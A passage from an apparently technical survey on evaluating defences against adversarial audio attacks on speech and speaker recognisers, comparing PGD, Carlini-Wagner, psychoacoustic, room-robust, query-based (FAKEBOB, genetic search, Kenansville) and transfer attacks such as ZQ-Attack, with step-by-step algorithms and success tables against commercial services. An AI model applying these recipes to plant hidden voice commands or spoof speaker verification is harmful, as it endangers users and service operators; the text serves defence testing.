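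The weight α (not PGD's step size) starts at 0.05. Every 20 steps, the attack multiplies α by 1.2 if the recogniser outputs the target, to put more weight on making the perturbation inaudible. Every 50 steps, it multiplies α by 0.8 if the recogniser does not output the target. All 1,000 attempts succeeded on the Lingvo recogniser.

Psychoacoustic attacks can probably escape the notice of a listener who has no original to compare. Qin and colleagues played single clips to people recruited online, who reported noise in 19% of clean clips, 23% of the psychoacoustic clips and 66% of clips made with Carlini-Wagner. When listeners heard the original and the psychoacoustic version together, they picked the original as more natural 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In the study by Schönherr and colleagues, 22 listeners transcribed original and altered speech about equally well, with error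 rates of 12.59% and 12.61%, and none understood the hidden command. Other listeners who compared the two side by side usually rated the original higher.

A psychoacoustic perturbation may contain more energy than an ordinary one. Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, added a masking penalty to PGD and made DeepSpeech output "open the door" for all 100 recordings they tried. The penalty made the perturbation stronger, lowering the signal-to-noise ratio from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, but an automatic speech-quality score rose from 3.3 to 4.0 out of 4.5. The attack therefore has no advantage over plain PGD under a fixed signal-to-noise budget, and may well be weaker. It is useful for testing whether a defence stops perturbations that people would not notice.

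Discarding inaudible sound is an obvious defence against attacks that hide their changes there. Schönherr and colleagues tried MP3 compression on their adversarial examples and found that it garbled the target sentence but did not restore the original one. The defence would have looked good if judged only by the attacker's success rate, even though the transcripts were still wrong.

### Surviving a loudspeaker and a room

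The attacks described so far are designed for an altered file that goes straight into the recogniser. If a loudspeaker plays the file, echoes from the walls blur the sound and usually destroy the effect. In simulated rooms, the Carlini-Wagner examples and the hidden examples of Qin and colleagues both had a success rate of 0%.

The remedy is to include the room in the optimisation. A room simulator takes the size of the room, the positions of loudspeaker and microphone and the strength of the echoes, and computes how a single click would arrive at the microphone. Convolving a recording with this response, which adds up delayed and weakened copies of it, gives the sound as heard in that room. If t stands for the effect of one room, the attack minimises the average loss over many rooms:

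minimise E_t[L(f(t(x + δ)), target)] subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Qin and colleagues use expectation over transformation (EOT): they draw one random room at each step, so over thousands of steps the perturbation adapts to rooms in general. They then raise the limit on the noise and keep only perturbations that work in all ten of a set of randomly drawn rooms.

In 100 simulated rooms that the attack had not used, the success rate rose from zero to 63%, or 65% with a slightly higher noise limit, but listeners now reported noise in every clip. With the masking penalty added, they reported noise in 83% of clips, compared with 6% of clean ones, and the success rate fell to about 50%. An example that was both hidden and robust to rooms took 16,000 steps to compute, compared with 5,000 for one that was only hidden.

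Qin and colleagues did not get their examples to work fully in a real room. Szurley and Kolter used real loudspeakers, but in a chamber built to absorb echoes. DeepSpeech with a language model output the exact target in three of four trials when the speech and the perturbation came from separate loudspeakers, but errors remained when both came from one. *Imperio* (2019) reported targeted attacks on Kaldi that worked when played through the air, even in rooms unknown to the attacker and with no direct line between loudspeaker and microphone.

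A tester needs room simulation only to test a claim that a defence resists audio played aloud. An attack made without it may fail after playback because of echoes rather than the defence. If the claim covers only uploaded files, room simulation is unnecessary work, because the attacker doesn't have to overcome echoes.

### The 2022 comparison across seven recognisers

The broadest comparison of these attacks, Olivier and Raj's *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022), is now mainly of historical interest because it predates Whisper. It covers attacks on seven recognisers of three kinds. Two were LSTMs, which process sound in order and retain information from earlier in the recording, and two were Transformers, which compare all parts of a recording at once. Each pair had one encoder-only model, which labels slices of sound, and one encoder-decoder model,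 which adds a second network that produces the sentence. The remaining three were versions of wav2vec 2.0, a Transformer first trained on speech without transcripts.

All seven recognisers were trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and Olivier and Raj attacked clean test recordings from the same collection. They ran PGD for 100 steps and Carlini-Wagner for 5,000 on every recogniser. For each Carlini-Wagner attack, they chose whichever of three target sentences was closest in length to the recording's true transcript.

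The researchers added three attacks that do not use the target's gradients. The genetic attack improves a population of perturbations by trial and error. They ran it for 2,000 rounds at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. Kenansville, the attack from the CAPTCHA screening, deletes frequencies. The third, labelled "pretraining attack" in the table, alters the audio over 500 steps to distort its internal representation in the public wav2vec 2.0 base model. The attacker then uses the altered audio against other recognisers. Carlini-Wagner and the genetic attack were so slow that the researchers ran them on only 100 recordings.

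| Recogniser | Clean word error rate | Carlini-Wagner success | Carlini-Wagner signal-to-noise ratio | Word error rate, genetic | Word error rate, pretraining attack at 30 dB | Same at 20 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, encoder-decoder | 5.02% | 66% | 14 dB | 25.49% | 6.89% | 23.48% |
| LSTM, encoder only | 6.15% | 91% | 23 dB | 24.27% | 7.91% | 23.23% |
| Transformer, encoder-decoder | 4.11% | 100% | 37 dB | 21.6% | 4.13% | 8.43% |
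| Transformer, encoder only | 5.88% | 100% | 40 dB | 20.63% | 6.31% | 12.85% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 6.27% | 100% | 35 dB | 13.19% | 28.64% | 82.28% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.53% | 100% | 35 dB | 16.63% | 48.79% | 96.36% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 2.85% | 100% | 32 dB | 11.08% | 3.4% | 9.95% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack made every Transformer and wav2vec 2.0 model output the exact target transcription with quiet noise. On the LSTMs, it needed much louder noise and still sometimes failed, with a word error rate against the target of 16.98% for the encoder-decoder version and 4.63% for the encoder-only version. Judged by this attack, LSTMs are the more robust design.

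The order reversed under PGD. Olivier and Raj plotted word error rates over a range of noise levels, and the Transformers held up better than the LSTMs. The two researchers had no firm explanation for the reversal. Encoder-decoders generally resisted both attacks better than encoder-only models. Olivier and Raj thought this might be because deeper networks give less useful gradients.

The 66% figure almost certainly understates how vulnerable such a network can be. Qin and colleagues succeeded 1,000 times out of 1,000 against Lingvo, which is also an encoder-decoder built mainly from LSTM layers. Carlini and Wagner had a 100% success rate against DeepSpeech, which uses LSTMs too. The two LSTMs in the 2022 comparison may differ from these in some way that matters, but it is just as likely that the common settings did not suit them. Either way, a tester who ran only Carlini-Wagner on the LSTM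 encoder-decoder would have thought it more robust than it proved to be against PGD.

The attacks without gradients were weak here. The genetic attack raised word error rates by 8 to 20 points, and Kenansville had no significant effect at signal-to-noise ratios above 20 dB. Kenansville had done far better in the CAPTCHA screening, where the examples had to transfer and sound quality could be much lower. Olivier and Raj suspected that Kenansville works best on recordings that are already hard to recognise.

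The attacks were also tested for transfer between recognisers. In the table, a high error rate means success for untargeted PGD, at 25 dB, but a low one means success for Carlini-Wagner, because its error rate is measured against the target sentence.

| Examples computed on | Played to | PGD, word error rate | Carlini-Wagner, word error rate against target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, encoder only | LSTM, encoder-decoder | 121% | 85.8% |
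| Transformer, encoder only | LSTM, encoder-decoder | 14.13% | 95.83% |
| LSTM, encoder only | Transformer, encoder-decoder | 34.28% | 108% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 80.01% | 48.15% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 84.38% | 61.11% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 large | 45.89% | 91.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 37.46% | 62.65% |

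PGD attacks transferred very well between the two LSTMs, which share an encoder, and between the two base versions of wav2vec 2.0, which started from the same pretrained network. Attacks designed to produce a chosen sentence transferred only partly, and only within the wav2vec 2.0 family. So PGD works better than Carlini-Wagner when the attacker has no access to the target model, even where Carlini-Wagner works better with full access.

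### Whisper and later recognisers

A standard attack may need changes before it works well on a new architecture. Later in 2022, Olivier and Raj found that plain Carlini-Wagner had trouble fooling Whisper. The first piece of text Whisper outputs was especially hard to push towards the target, so they doubled its weight in the loss. The modified attack ran for up to 2,000 steps, or about 25 minutes per sentence on the medium model, and its target was always "OK Google, browse to evil.com". They compared nine versions of Whisper with an ordinary Transformer from the SpeechBrain toolkit. Whisper versions with names ending in "en" are English-only.

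| Model | Clean word error rate | PGD at 35 dB | PGD at 40 dB | Carlini-Wagner success | Carlini-Wagner signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 2.4% | 75.9% | 63.2% | 100% | 37 dB |
| tiny.en | 3.4% | 99.0% | 87.8% | 94.1% | 41.3 dB |
| base.en | 3.0% | 92.8% | 81.7% | 100% | 38.7 dB |
| small.en | 1.9% | 67.2% | 53.9% | 82.4% | 40.0 dB |
| medium.en | 1.7% | 52.9% | 39.3% | 76.5% | 40.5 dB |
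| tiny | 5.8% | 103% | 96.1% | 82.3% | 36.6 dB |
| base | 3.4% | 90.3% | 80.4% | 76.5% | 35.1 dB |
| small | 2.0% | 75.4% | 61.5% | 52.9% | 32.0 dB |
| medium | 1.5% | 49.5% | 38.9% | 64.7% | 29.5 dB |
| large | 1.6% | 45.3% | 34.1% | 82.4% | 26.6 dB |

Larger models were more robust to PGD. Carlini-Wagner again gave a different order, succeeding more often against the large model (82.4%) than the small multilingual one (52.9%), though it needed louder noise to do so. The Carlini-Wagner result is less reliable because that attack was run on only 17 sentences, compared with 75 for PGD, and the difference between the two models is just five sentences.

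In the same study, the attack that needed the least computation targeted a weak component, language detection, instead of the transcript. Multilingual Whisper detects the spoken language before transcribing it. Olivier and Raj made the medium model detect the wrong language with only 30 steps of PGD at 45 dB, which raised its word error rate on Armenian and Lithuanian above 100%. The attack did less damage in languages well represented in Whisper's training data, such as Italian.

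Comparisons from 2026 are narrower. Prescott and colleagues tested Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 with untargeted attacks only. Nafez and colleagues compared eight attacks in which the attackers had no access to the defended models. They made Carlini-Wagner untargeted by having it raise the loss on the correct transcript. PGD with 1,000 steps beat this version of Carlini-Wagner by 0.5 to 3.2 points in five of six cases, and lost by one point on Whisper in Polish. The 50-step variant with random changes to the sound was the strongest of the eight attacks in five of the six cases.

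Other recent papers use PGD and Carlini-Wagner as baselines for a new attack, sometimes with settings too weak to show how strong they are. In *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026) attacked classifiers and a speaker-verification system. They ran PGD for ten steps, each as large as the total change allowed. If PGD starts from zero and uses the usual sign update, the change to each audio sample can then only be zero or the maximum in either direction. They ran Carlini-Wagner for 50 steps, a hundredth of the number Carlini and Wagner had allowed on speech. On spoken commands, PGD succeeded in 45.65% of untargeted attempts and Carlini-Wagner in 77.60%, but the paper lists a noise limit only for PGD, so these figures do not show which method is stronger.

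In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) attack live speech recognition with a neural network that takes the start of a sentence, uses a language model to guess the next words, and produces noise for the three seconds that follow. To set an upper bound for comparison, they also ran 40 steps of PGD with access to the entire recording and its correct transcript. On wav2vec 2.0 at 20 dB, PGD reached word error rates of 12% to 17%, while the live attack reached 35.6% at its best. In several settings, a single fixed noise pattern added to every recording also caused more errors than PGD.

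PGD had the same noise budget as the live attack, so it could in principle have found every perturbation that the live attack produced. Its weaker result therefore cannot mean that knowing the whole recording is a handicap. PGD missed perturbations that caused about twice as many errors, so its 17% was far below the maximum possible within that budget. Xie and colleagues discovered this only because they had a very different attack to compare it with.

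## When should the test use attacks that do not need the target's gradients?

A tester has two reasons to run an attack that does not use the defended system's gradients. One is a black-box threat model, for instance when the defence protects a closed commercial service. The other is possible gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every sample of the waveform to one of a few levels. A slight change to a sample usually does not change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Harmful perturbations may still exist, and a gradient-free attack may find them. If it succeeds where PGD failed, this suggests that PGD was not working properly.

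Attackers can work without access to the target's gradients in four main ways. They can evolve perturbations by trial and error, estimate the gradient from the target's outputs, delete parts of the sound, or compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target.

### Genetic search

A genetic search needs only a score for each recording, such as the probability that the recogniser gives to the attacker's chosen sentence.

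1. Make a population of copies of the recording, each with different faint noise.
2. Send every copy to the target and note its score.
3. Keep the best copies and combine them in pairs, taking some of the noise from one and the rest from the other.
4. Add small random changes and go back to step 2.

Each round uses one query per copy, so 100 copies and 3,000 rounds take 300,000 queries. Published attacks have needed about that many. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists an attack by Taori and colleagues that combines genetic search with gradient estimation. The paper reports that this attack needs about 300,000 queries per example and succeeds about 40% of the time.

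Many speech services return a transcript without a score. Occam, a later attack that also evolves its perturbations, needs only the transcript. Fang and colleagues ran it against services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI, and it produced all ten chosen commands on each. It took about 30,000 queries, and the signal-to-noise ratio was only 12.5 dB, so the perturbation had almost a quarter of the recording's magnitude. Most services charge for each query, as Abdullah and colleagues point out in *SoK*, and a service may also notice thousands of nearly identical recordings.

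### Estimating the gradient, as FAKEBOB does

*Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of attacking a speaker-recognition system through queries. Gradient estimation clearly outperformed particle swarm optimisation, a population search similar to a genetic one, so the paper's attack, FAKEBOB, uses gradient estimation.

The system under attack gives each enrolled speaker a score. It names the speaker with the highest score, but only if that score reaches a threshold θ, and otherwise rejects the voice. To pass as speaker t, an attacker must push t's score, S_t, above both the threshold and every other speaker's score. The quantity to minimise is therefore

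f(x) = max(θ, highest score of any other speaker) − S_t,

and the attack has succeeded once f is zero or less. Each step goes as follows.

1. Draw 25 random noise patterns and add the exact opposite of each, which makes 50 patterns, u₁ to u₅₀.
2. Add each pattern to the recording at a very low level, σ = 0.001, and query the system with the result.
3. Average the patterns, each weighted by the value of f that it produced: g = (1 / 50σ) · Σ f(x + σuⱼ) · uⱼ.
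4. Move every sample of the recording by a fixed amount against the sign of g, and clip the total change to the budget, as in PGD.

If a pattern and its opposite give the same f, they cancel in the average. If one gives a lower f than the other, the average points away from it, so a step against g moves the recording towards it. A four-second recording has 64,000 samples, so 25 random directions give only a crude estimate of the gradient, but the errors largely average out over many steps.

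The attacker also has to estimate the acceptance threshold θ, which the system does not reveal. FAKEBOB takes the top score of a rejected recording and adds a tenth to it as a first guess. It then alters the recording until its score reaches the guess. If the system still rejects the recording, FAKEBOB raises the guess and continues. It uses the score at the first acceptance as its estimate. In one test, the estimate was 1.47 and the true threshold was 1.45.

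FAKEBOB made two open-source systems accept 99% of recordings as the chosen speaker while changing each sample by at most 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1. The signal-to-noise ratio was about 31 dB. The attack took an average of 38 steps (1,900 queries) on one system and 86 steps (4,300 queries) on the other. It also succeeded every time on Talentedsoft, a commercial Chinese service, after about 2,500 queries on average.

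The attack can need many more queries against a good defence. If a tester allows 200 steps with 200 samples each, the limit is 40,000 queries per recording, or four million for 100 recordings. At a tenth of a second per query, one recording takes up to 67 minutes and the whole test can take more than four and a half days. An attack that succeeds can stop early, but one that fails uses all 40,000 queries, so the test takes longest when the defence works. Even the original attack took several minutes per example, which *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems* (2022), a survey, describes as a limit on its practical use.

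An attack that estimates the gradient from queries accounts for the defence automatically, because every query passes through the whole defended system. Chen and colleagues ran FAKEBOB directly against a system with local smoothing, which replaces each sample with a value computed from its neighbours. The smoothing made the attack require more computation but did not stop it.

Some kinds of masking still affect gradient estimation. If a defence rounds the sound so coarsely that noise at σ = 0.001 rarely changes the score, the estimated gradient is also close to zero, and the tester needs a larger σ. If a defence is random, two queries with the same recording give different scores, so the tester needs more samples to measure the effect of the noise patterns. Random scores cause the same problem for genetic search.

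### Kenansville and its conflicting results

In *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019) suspected that speech recognisers depend on faint components of the audio that people do not need to understand speech. Their attack, Kenansville, removes those components.

1. Split the recording into its frequency components with a Fourier transform, which gives the strength of each one.
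2. Set every component below a chosen strength to zero.
3. Turn the remaining components back into sound and send it to the recogniser.
4. If the transcript is still correct, delete more. If it is wrong, delete less, to preserve the sound quality.

The attack halves the range of possible thresholds with each query, so it needs very few queries. The researchers used at most 15. It uses no gradients or scores, but it cannot make the target output a chosen transcript, so it can only test a defence against untargeted attacks.

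On recordings of the 1,000 most common English words, the attack made each of five recognisers fail on at least 85% of words before the distortion reached the average for GSM phone compression. In a telephone listening test, 61 people transcribed altered passages with 90% accuracy and unaltered ones with 98%. The researchers reported no significant difference at their 1% threshold, but it would have been significant at the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.024).

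Later comparisons gave different results for Kenansville. In the CAPTCHA screening, it disrupted commercial recognisers far more than PGD or Carlini-Wagner did. In Olivier and Raj's 2022 comparison, it had no significant effect at signal-to-noise ratios above 20 dB. Both results can be right, because the tests differed in their distortion limits, recordings and goals.

The distortion limit probably matters most. Kenansville's perturbation is exactly the sound that it deletes, so a signal-to-noise ratio determines how much it may delete:

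share of energy deleted = 10^(−SNR/10).

At 20 dB the attack may delete 1% of the recording's energy, and at 10 dB it may delete 10%. Olivier and Raj's result therefore concerns deletions of less than 1%. The CAPTCHA researchers allowed as much distortion as GSM causes. The two limits have no fixed conversion because the 2019 paper measures GSM's distortion as a mean squared error, which does not adjust for the recording's loudness.

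The recordings differed too. CAPTCHAs give a recogniser little context for guessing an unclear sound, while Olivier and Raj's audiobook sentences give more. But context doesn't always help. When Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues deleted half the components of a single speech sound, lasting 31 milliseconds on average, some recognisers also got the following words wrong.

The CAPTCHA researchers needed examples that transfer, and PGD and Carlini-Wagner lost most of their effectiveness when transferred. Olivier and Raj ran both attacks directly on each target, so transfer did not weaken them. Kenansville is therefore a reasonable test of a claim that a recogniser copes with any speech people can understand, but a poor test of a claim about perturbations people would hardly notice.

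### Do perturbations transfer between speech recognisers?

Gradient masking in the target does not affect a perturbation computed on a substitute model, and the attacker may not need to query the target at all. Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about whether such attacks work when the attacker wants a speech recogniser to output a chosen sentence.

Abdullah and colleagues concluded in *SoK* that targeted adversarial examples made on one speech recognition model almost never work on another. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters. They ran Carlini-Wagner on 98 recordings that all the copies transcribed correctly, taking 1,000 steps towards each of 11 phrases, such as "open the door". This gave 17,243 examples that worked on the copy used to make them. None made another copy output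 the chosen phrase, and the phrase was not among the other copies' ten most likely transcripts. About 240,000 examples made with PGD also failed. Copies trained with the same seed were no easier to attack, which the researchers attributed to small random differences in how graphics cards carry out the training.

The transfer attacks had some success only when the target phrase was almost the same as the original. When the target was the recogniser's second most likely transcript, 6.5% of the quieter examples and 40% of the louder ones transferred. With the third most likely transcript, the figures fell to 3% and 31%.

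In these experiments, only the exact chosen phrase counted as a success, so a copy that output nonsense counted as a failure. The results therefore don't show that untargeted attacks fail to transfer. Olivier and Raj later found that untargeted PGD transferred very well between related recognisers.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, argued that the failed examples were too closely fitted to one model. They also ran Carlini-Wagner on DeepSpeech, but added random noise and a frequency filter to the optimisation so that the perturbation had to survive small changes. They hid each of ten commands in a two-second song clip, and five of the commands transferred to Microsoft's speech service. For "turn off the light", 87 of the 92 examples that worked on DeepSpeech also worked on Microsoft's service, yet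 none worked on the next two versions of DeepSpeech. Similarity between models therefore cannot be the only factor in whether an example transfers.

However, the perturbations were loud, with signal-to-noise ratios of about 4 to 12 dB. Their magnitude was between a quarter and almost two thirds of the song's. The success criterion was also lenient, because an example counted if the command appeared anywhere among Microsoft's five most likely transcripts, even if the service would have output a different one.

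Fang and colleagues' ZQ-Attack met a stricter criterion for success at a lower noise level and without any queries. It uses four substitute models, two of them convolutional networks and two built on Transformers.

1. A speech synthesiser reads the command aloud.
2. The attack mixes this speech into a song, trying different positions, and finds the lowest volume at which all four substitutes still transcribe the mixture as the command.
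3. It then refines the perturbation on one substitute after another, in a new random order each round. At each substitute, it averages the gradients at the starting perturbation and at the versions already refined on earlier substitutes.
4. It limits the change to each sample to a fixed share of the song's level at that moment, and keeps every version that all four substitutes transcribe as the command.

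All ten commands worked on the services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI, at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 21.9 dB. A command counted as working in this test only if the service's transcript matched it exactly. Plain Carlini-Wagner examples produced none of the ten on the same services. The average success rate rose from 81% with one substitute to 99% with two and 100% with four. The signal-to-noise ratio with four was also more than 5 dB higher than with one.

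The 100% is the share of commands for which at least one example worked. An attacker who cannot query the service would not know which example to use. In a separate test with Siri and Alexa, where a loudspeaker played ten examples per command up to three times each, an average of 6.6 of the ten worked. *ZQ-Attack* also succeeded on all 16 open recognisers tested, but ten of these were larger versions of the substitutes.

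Each of these recordings starts from a real spoken command, so it is also debatable how far they exploit a weakness that people do not share. Thirty-eight people listening on headphones reported background speech in 46% of the altered songs, and had recognised 23% of the commands after a second hearing. They recognised fewer than 4% through an ordinary loudspeaker.

Although their conclusions differ, both sides found that ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples fail on other recognisers. The later attacks succeeded because they used more noise, made the perturbation withstand changes or fitted it to several models at once. If a tester sends plain Carlini-Wagner examples to a defended service and they fail, the tester learns almost nothing about the defence, since the examples would probably have failed without it. The same problem affects detectors that compare the transcripts of several recognisers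 and raise an alarm when they differ. These detectors rely on examples not transferring, and all ten ZQ-Attack commands got past one, whether it used two, three or four recognisers.

### Fine-tuned copies of public models

Abdullah and colleagues suggested one exception to their finding. Adversarial examples might transfer from a public model to a fine-tuned version of it, since fine-tuning may not change the model's decisions much. Nafez and colleagues confirmed this for untargeted attacks on four public recognisers fine-tuned in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Perturbations computed on the public model still worked after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

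Their defence, TransferBreaker, trains the private model on perturbations computed on the public model and on perturbations computed with both models' gradients. It also penalises the private model if its internal representation of the perturbed speech moves away from the public model's representation of the clean recording. The table gives word error rates averaged across the four recognisers and three languages.

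| How the private model was trained | Clean recordings | Attack computed on the public model |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| with standard adversarial training | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| with TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

The 27.8% figure applies to an attacker who uses the public model unchanged. Nafez and colleagues also tested three recognisers in Polish and Portuguese using a substitute trained with the same defence. Word error rates rose on all three, from 17–33% to 37–49%, although the attacker still sent no queries and never saw the private model. A tester evaluating a defence against transfer attacks should therefore train at least one substitute with that defence.

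### What the tester gives up

Attacks that do not use the target's gradients are usually more resource-intensive, louder or weaker than those that do. The table compares what some of them need from the target and what they achieve.

| Attack | Output it needs from the target | Queries per example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues | scores | about 300,000 | chosen sentence in about 40% of attempts |
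| Occam | transcript | about 30,000 | ten of ten commands on four services, at 12.5 dB |
| FAKEBOB on Talentedsoft | scores and decision | about 2,500 | accepted as the chosen speaker in every attempt |
| Kenansville | transcript | at most 15 | a wrong transcript, but not a chosen one |
| ZQ-Attack | none | 0 | ten of ten commands on four services, at 21.9 dB |

FAKEBOB shows how much less effective an attack can be when the target doesn't return scores. Microsoft's Azure service for identifying speakers returned only a name and a rough level of confidence, so Chen and colleagues had to compute the perturbations on a substitute. They raised the limit on the change to each sample from 0.002 to 0.05, which lowered the signal-to-noise ratio from about 31 dB to 6.8 dB, but still only 26% of the recordings passed as the chosen speaker. Azure's speaker-verification service rejected 190 of 200 altered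 recordings as too noisy and accepted one of the other ten. The paper reports a success rate of 10%, but the rate over all 200 attempts is 0.5%.

A white-box attack is normally the stronger test of a system that anyone can download, as it was in Olivier and Raj's comparison. A tester whose claim covers white-box attackers should therefore use a gradient-free attack in addition to PGD or Carlini-Wagner.

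To check for gradient masking, the easiest attack to try first is usually a transfer attack from the same model with the defence removed. The tester already has that model, and it is more closely related to the target than any other substitute. If the defended system returns scores, as speaker recognisers and command classifiers usually do, a FAKEBOB-style attack is a good second check because it searches for adversarial examples by querying the defended system itself.

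For a closed service, the threat model should include which outputs the attacker sees and how many queries they can make. A tester who runs the defended system on their own computers pays no fee per query and can make many more. Reporting the success rate at several query counts shows whether the defence stops the attack or only increases the number of queries it needs. Tests on a live commercial service are harder to repeat because the provider can change the model at any time. Fang and colleagues found that KENKU, an earlier attack, succeeded with all ten commands on Microsoft's service but none on Alibaba's, and they suspected that Alibaba had updated its recogniser.

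## How can attacks be compared at equal audibility?

Almost any attack succeeds more often when it may add more noise, so a success rate means little unless the distortion is reported with it. Published limits on distortion differ widely. *WaveGuard* (2021), which proposes a detector of adversarial audio, lists earlier attacks that changed no sample by more than 100 or 400, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is about 32,768. Its own tests, meant to find where the defence fails, used limits of 500, 1,000 and 4,000. A limit of 4,000 allows clearly audible noise, 32 dB louder than a limit of 100 allows.

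A tester can compare how often attacks succeed at the same level of distortion, or how much distortion each needs to reach the same success rate. Both methods need a measure of distortion, and none of the common ones matches human hearing well.

### What the measures count and what they miss

The maximum-amplitude norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single sample. A one-sample click and a steady hiss have the same value if they peak at the same level, although the hiss is much easier to hear. The energy norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the summed squares of the changes. It grows with the length of the recording and does not depend on when the noise occurs. If an attack changes each of the 16,000 samples in one second by 0.002, the energy norm is about 0.25. A one-sample click with the same energy norm has a peak about 126 times higher. Szurley and Kolter chose an energy limit because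 it lets the attack concentrate on parts of the recording.

Unlike either norm, the signal-to-noise ratio accounts for how loud the recording is, because it compares the energy norms of the recording and the perturbation. Suppose a perturbation has a typical (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.002. If the recording's typical amplitude is 0.05, the ratio is 25, so the perturbation is 20 · log₁₀(25), or about 28 dB, below the speech. If the recording's amplitude is only 0.01, the ratio falls to 5, or 14 dB. The same ε is therefore a much harder test for a defence on quiet speech. To stay 28 dB below the quieter recording, the perturbation would have to shrink to 0.0004. Testers who limit the change to each sample should bring all recordings to a similar level first, or at least report the resulting signal-to-noise ratios.

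Loudness also varies within a recording. The segmental signal-to-noise ratio deals with this by averaging over short segments. Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, use segments of 16 milliseconds:

segmental SNR = (1/K) · Σ 10 · log₁₀(Eₓ / E_δ),

where K is the number of segments and Eₓ and E_δ are the energies of the recording and the perturbation in each one. Take a recording that is half speech at 0.05 and half pause at 0.001, with noise of 0.002 throughout. The ordinary ratio is 25 dB, because the speech contains nearly all the energy. The segmental ratio is the average of 28 dB and −6 dB, which is 11 dB, and it reflects the hiss that a listener would hear in the pause. But near-silent segments can dominate the average, and the measure still ignores frequency. It is also unreliable across different kinds of sound. Eisenhofer and colleagues found higher values for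 music than for speech, although the altered clips sounded similarly distorted.

Psychoacoustic attacks hide their noise using masking thresholds, which set a separate limit for each moment and frequency. These thresholds come closest to measuring audibility, but they describe an average listener at an assumed playback volume. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) lowered the thresholds by 12 dB because listeners in earlier studies had still noticed attacks based on them.

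PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality) compares the altered recording with the original and predicts how people would rate it, from −0.5 to 4.5. Its designers built it for telephone networks and codecs, so it may misjudge noise that an attacker has optimised. Szurley and Kolter used it instead of listening tests. When they put more weight on masking, the score came close to the maximum, and they concluded that a listener would hear no difference.

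STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) predicts how well people can understand speech. It is a poor measure of how audible an attack is, because a loud hiss can leave every word clear. It can also fail as a measure of intelligibility when an attacker optimises for it. Schwarzer and colleagues tried to make noise-removal software output a chosen sentence. Some outputs had STOI scores above 0.5 when compared with that sentence, yet a listener could hear at most a faint, robotic hint of it.

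*On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) showed that neural networks that predict speech quality are themselves vulnerable to adversarial examples. Schwarzer and colleagues found that optimising attacks against such a network mostly made them better at fooling it. A tester should therefore not judge an attack by the measure used to optimise it.

*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2025) checked several measures against the judgements of 200 volunteers, who compared 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips. None of the alterations came from an optimised attack. Agreement was scored by rank correlation, where 1 means that a measure puts the clips in the same order as the listeners and 0 means no relation. The signal-to-noise ratio scored 0.18 against similarity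 ratings and 0.26 when listeners chose the closer of two clips, while the best existing measure scored 0.35 and 0.44. These figures probably understate how well the signal-to-noise ratio ranks added noise, because some of the alterations changed the music's speed or pitch. Such changes misalign the samples, which lowers the ratio even if the clips sound alike.

### The 2023 comparison with listeners

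Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, compared four versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack on one speech recogniser. The plain version limited the perturbation's energy, and the psychoacoustic version penalised sound above the masking threshold. The other two added random simulated rooms to the optimisation, so that the attack might still work after playback. They ran each version on 50 recordings with four target sentences, for at least 5,000 steps.

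The table's second column shows how often the search reached the target at least once, before any playback. Word error rates are measured against the target sentence, so a lower rate is better for the attacker.

| Attack | Search reached target | Signal-to-noise ratio | Word error rate in simulated rooms | Clips judged clean | Quality rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plain | 94.5% | 22.7 dB | 100% | 14% | 2.58 |
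| psychoacoustic | 95.5% | 7.1 dB | 100% | 36% | 1.18 |
| plain, with rooms | 71.5% | 15.6 dB | 36.5% | 2% | 3.68 |
| psychoacoustic, with rooms | 76.5% | 3.6 dB | 26.4% | 6% | 2.56 |

The psychoacoustic perturbation had about 37 times the energy of the plain one, yet listeners preferred it. Comparing the two attacks by signal-to-noise ratio would have wrongly identified the plain one as less audible. The paper's abstract incorrectly states that the psychoacoustic versions had a better signal-to-noise ratio, when the results show a worse one.

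The main trade-off was between keeping the noise hard to hear and making the attack work after playback. Including simulated rooms in the search made it fail more often and made the noise easier to hear, with or without the masking penalty. The psychoacoustic attack with rooms sounded about as good as the plain attack and worked far better in simulated rooms, but its search reached the target less often. The masking penalty did not reduce success in simulation.

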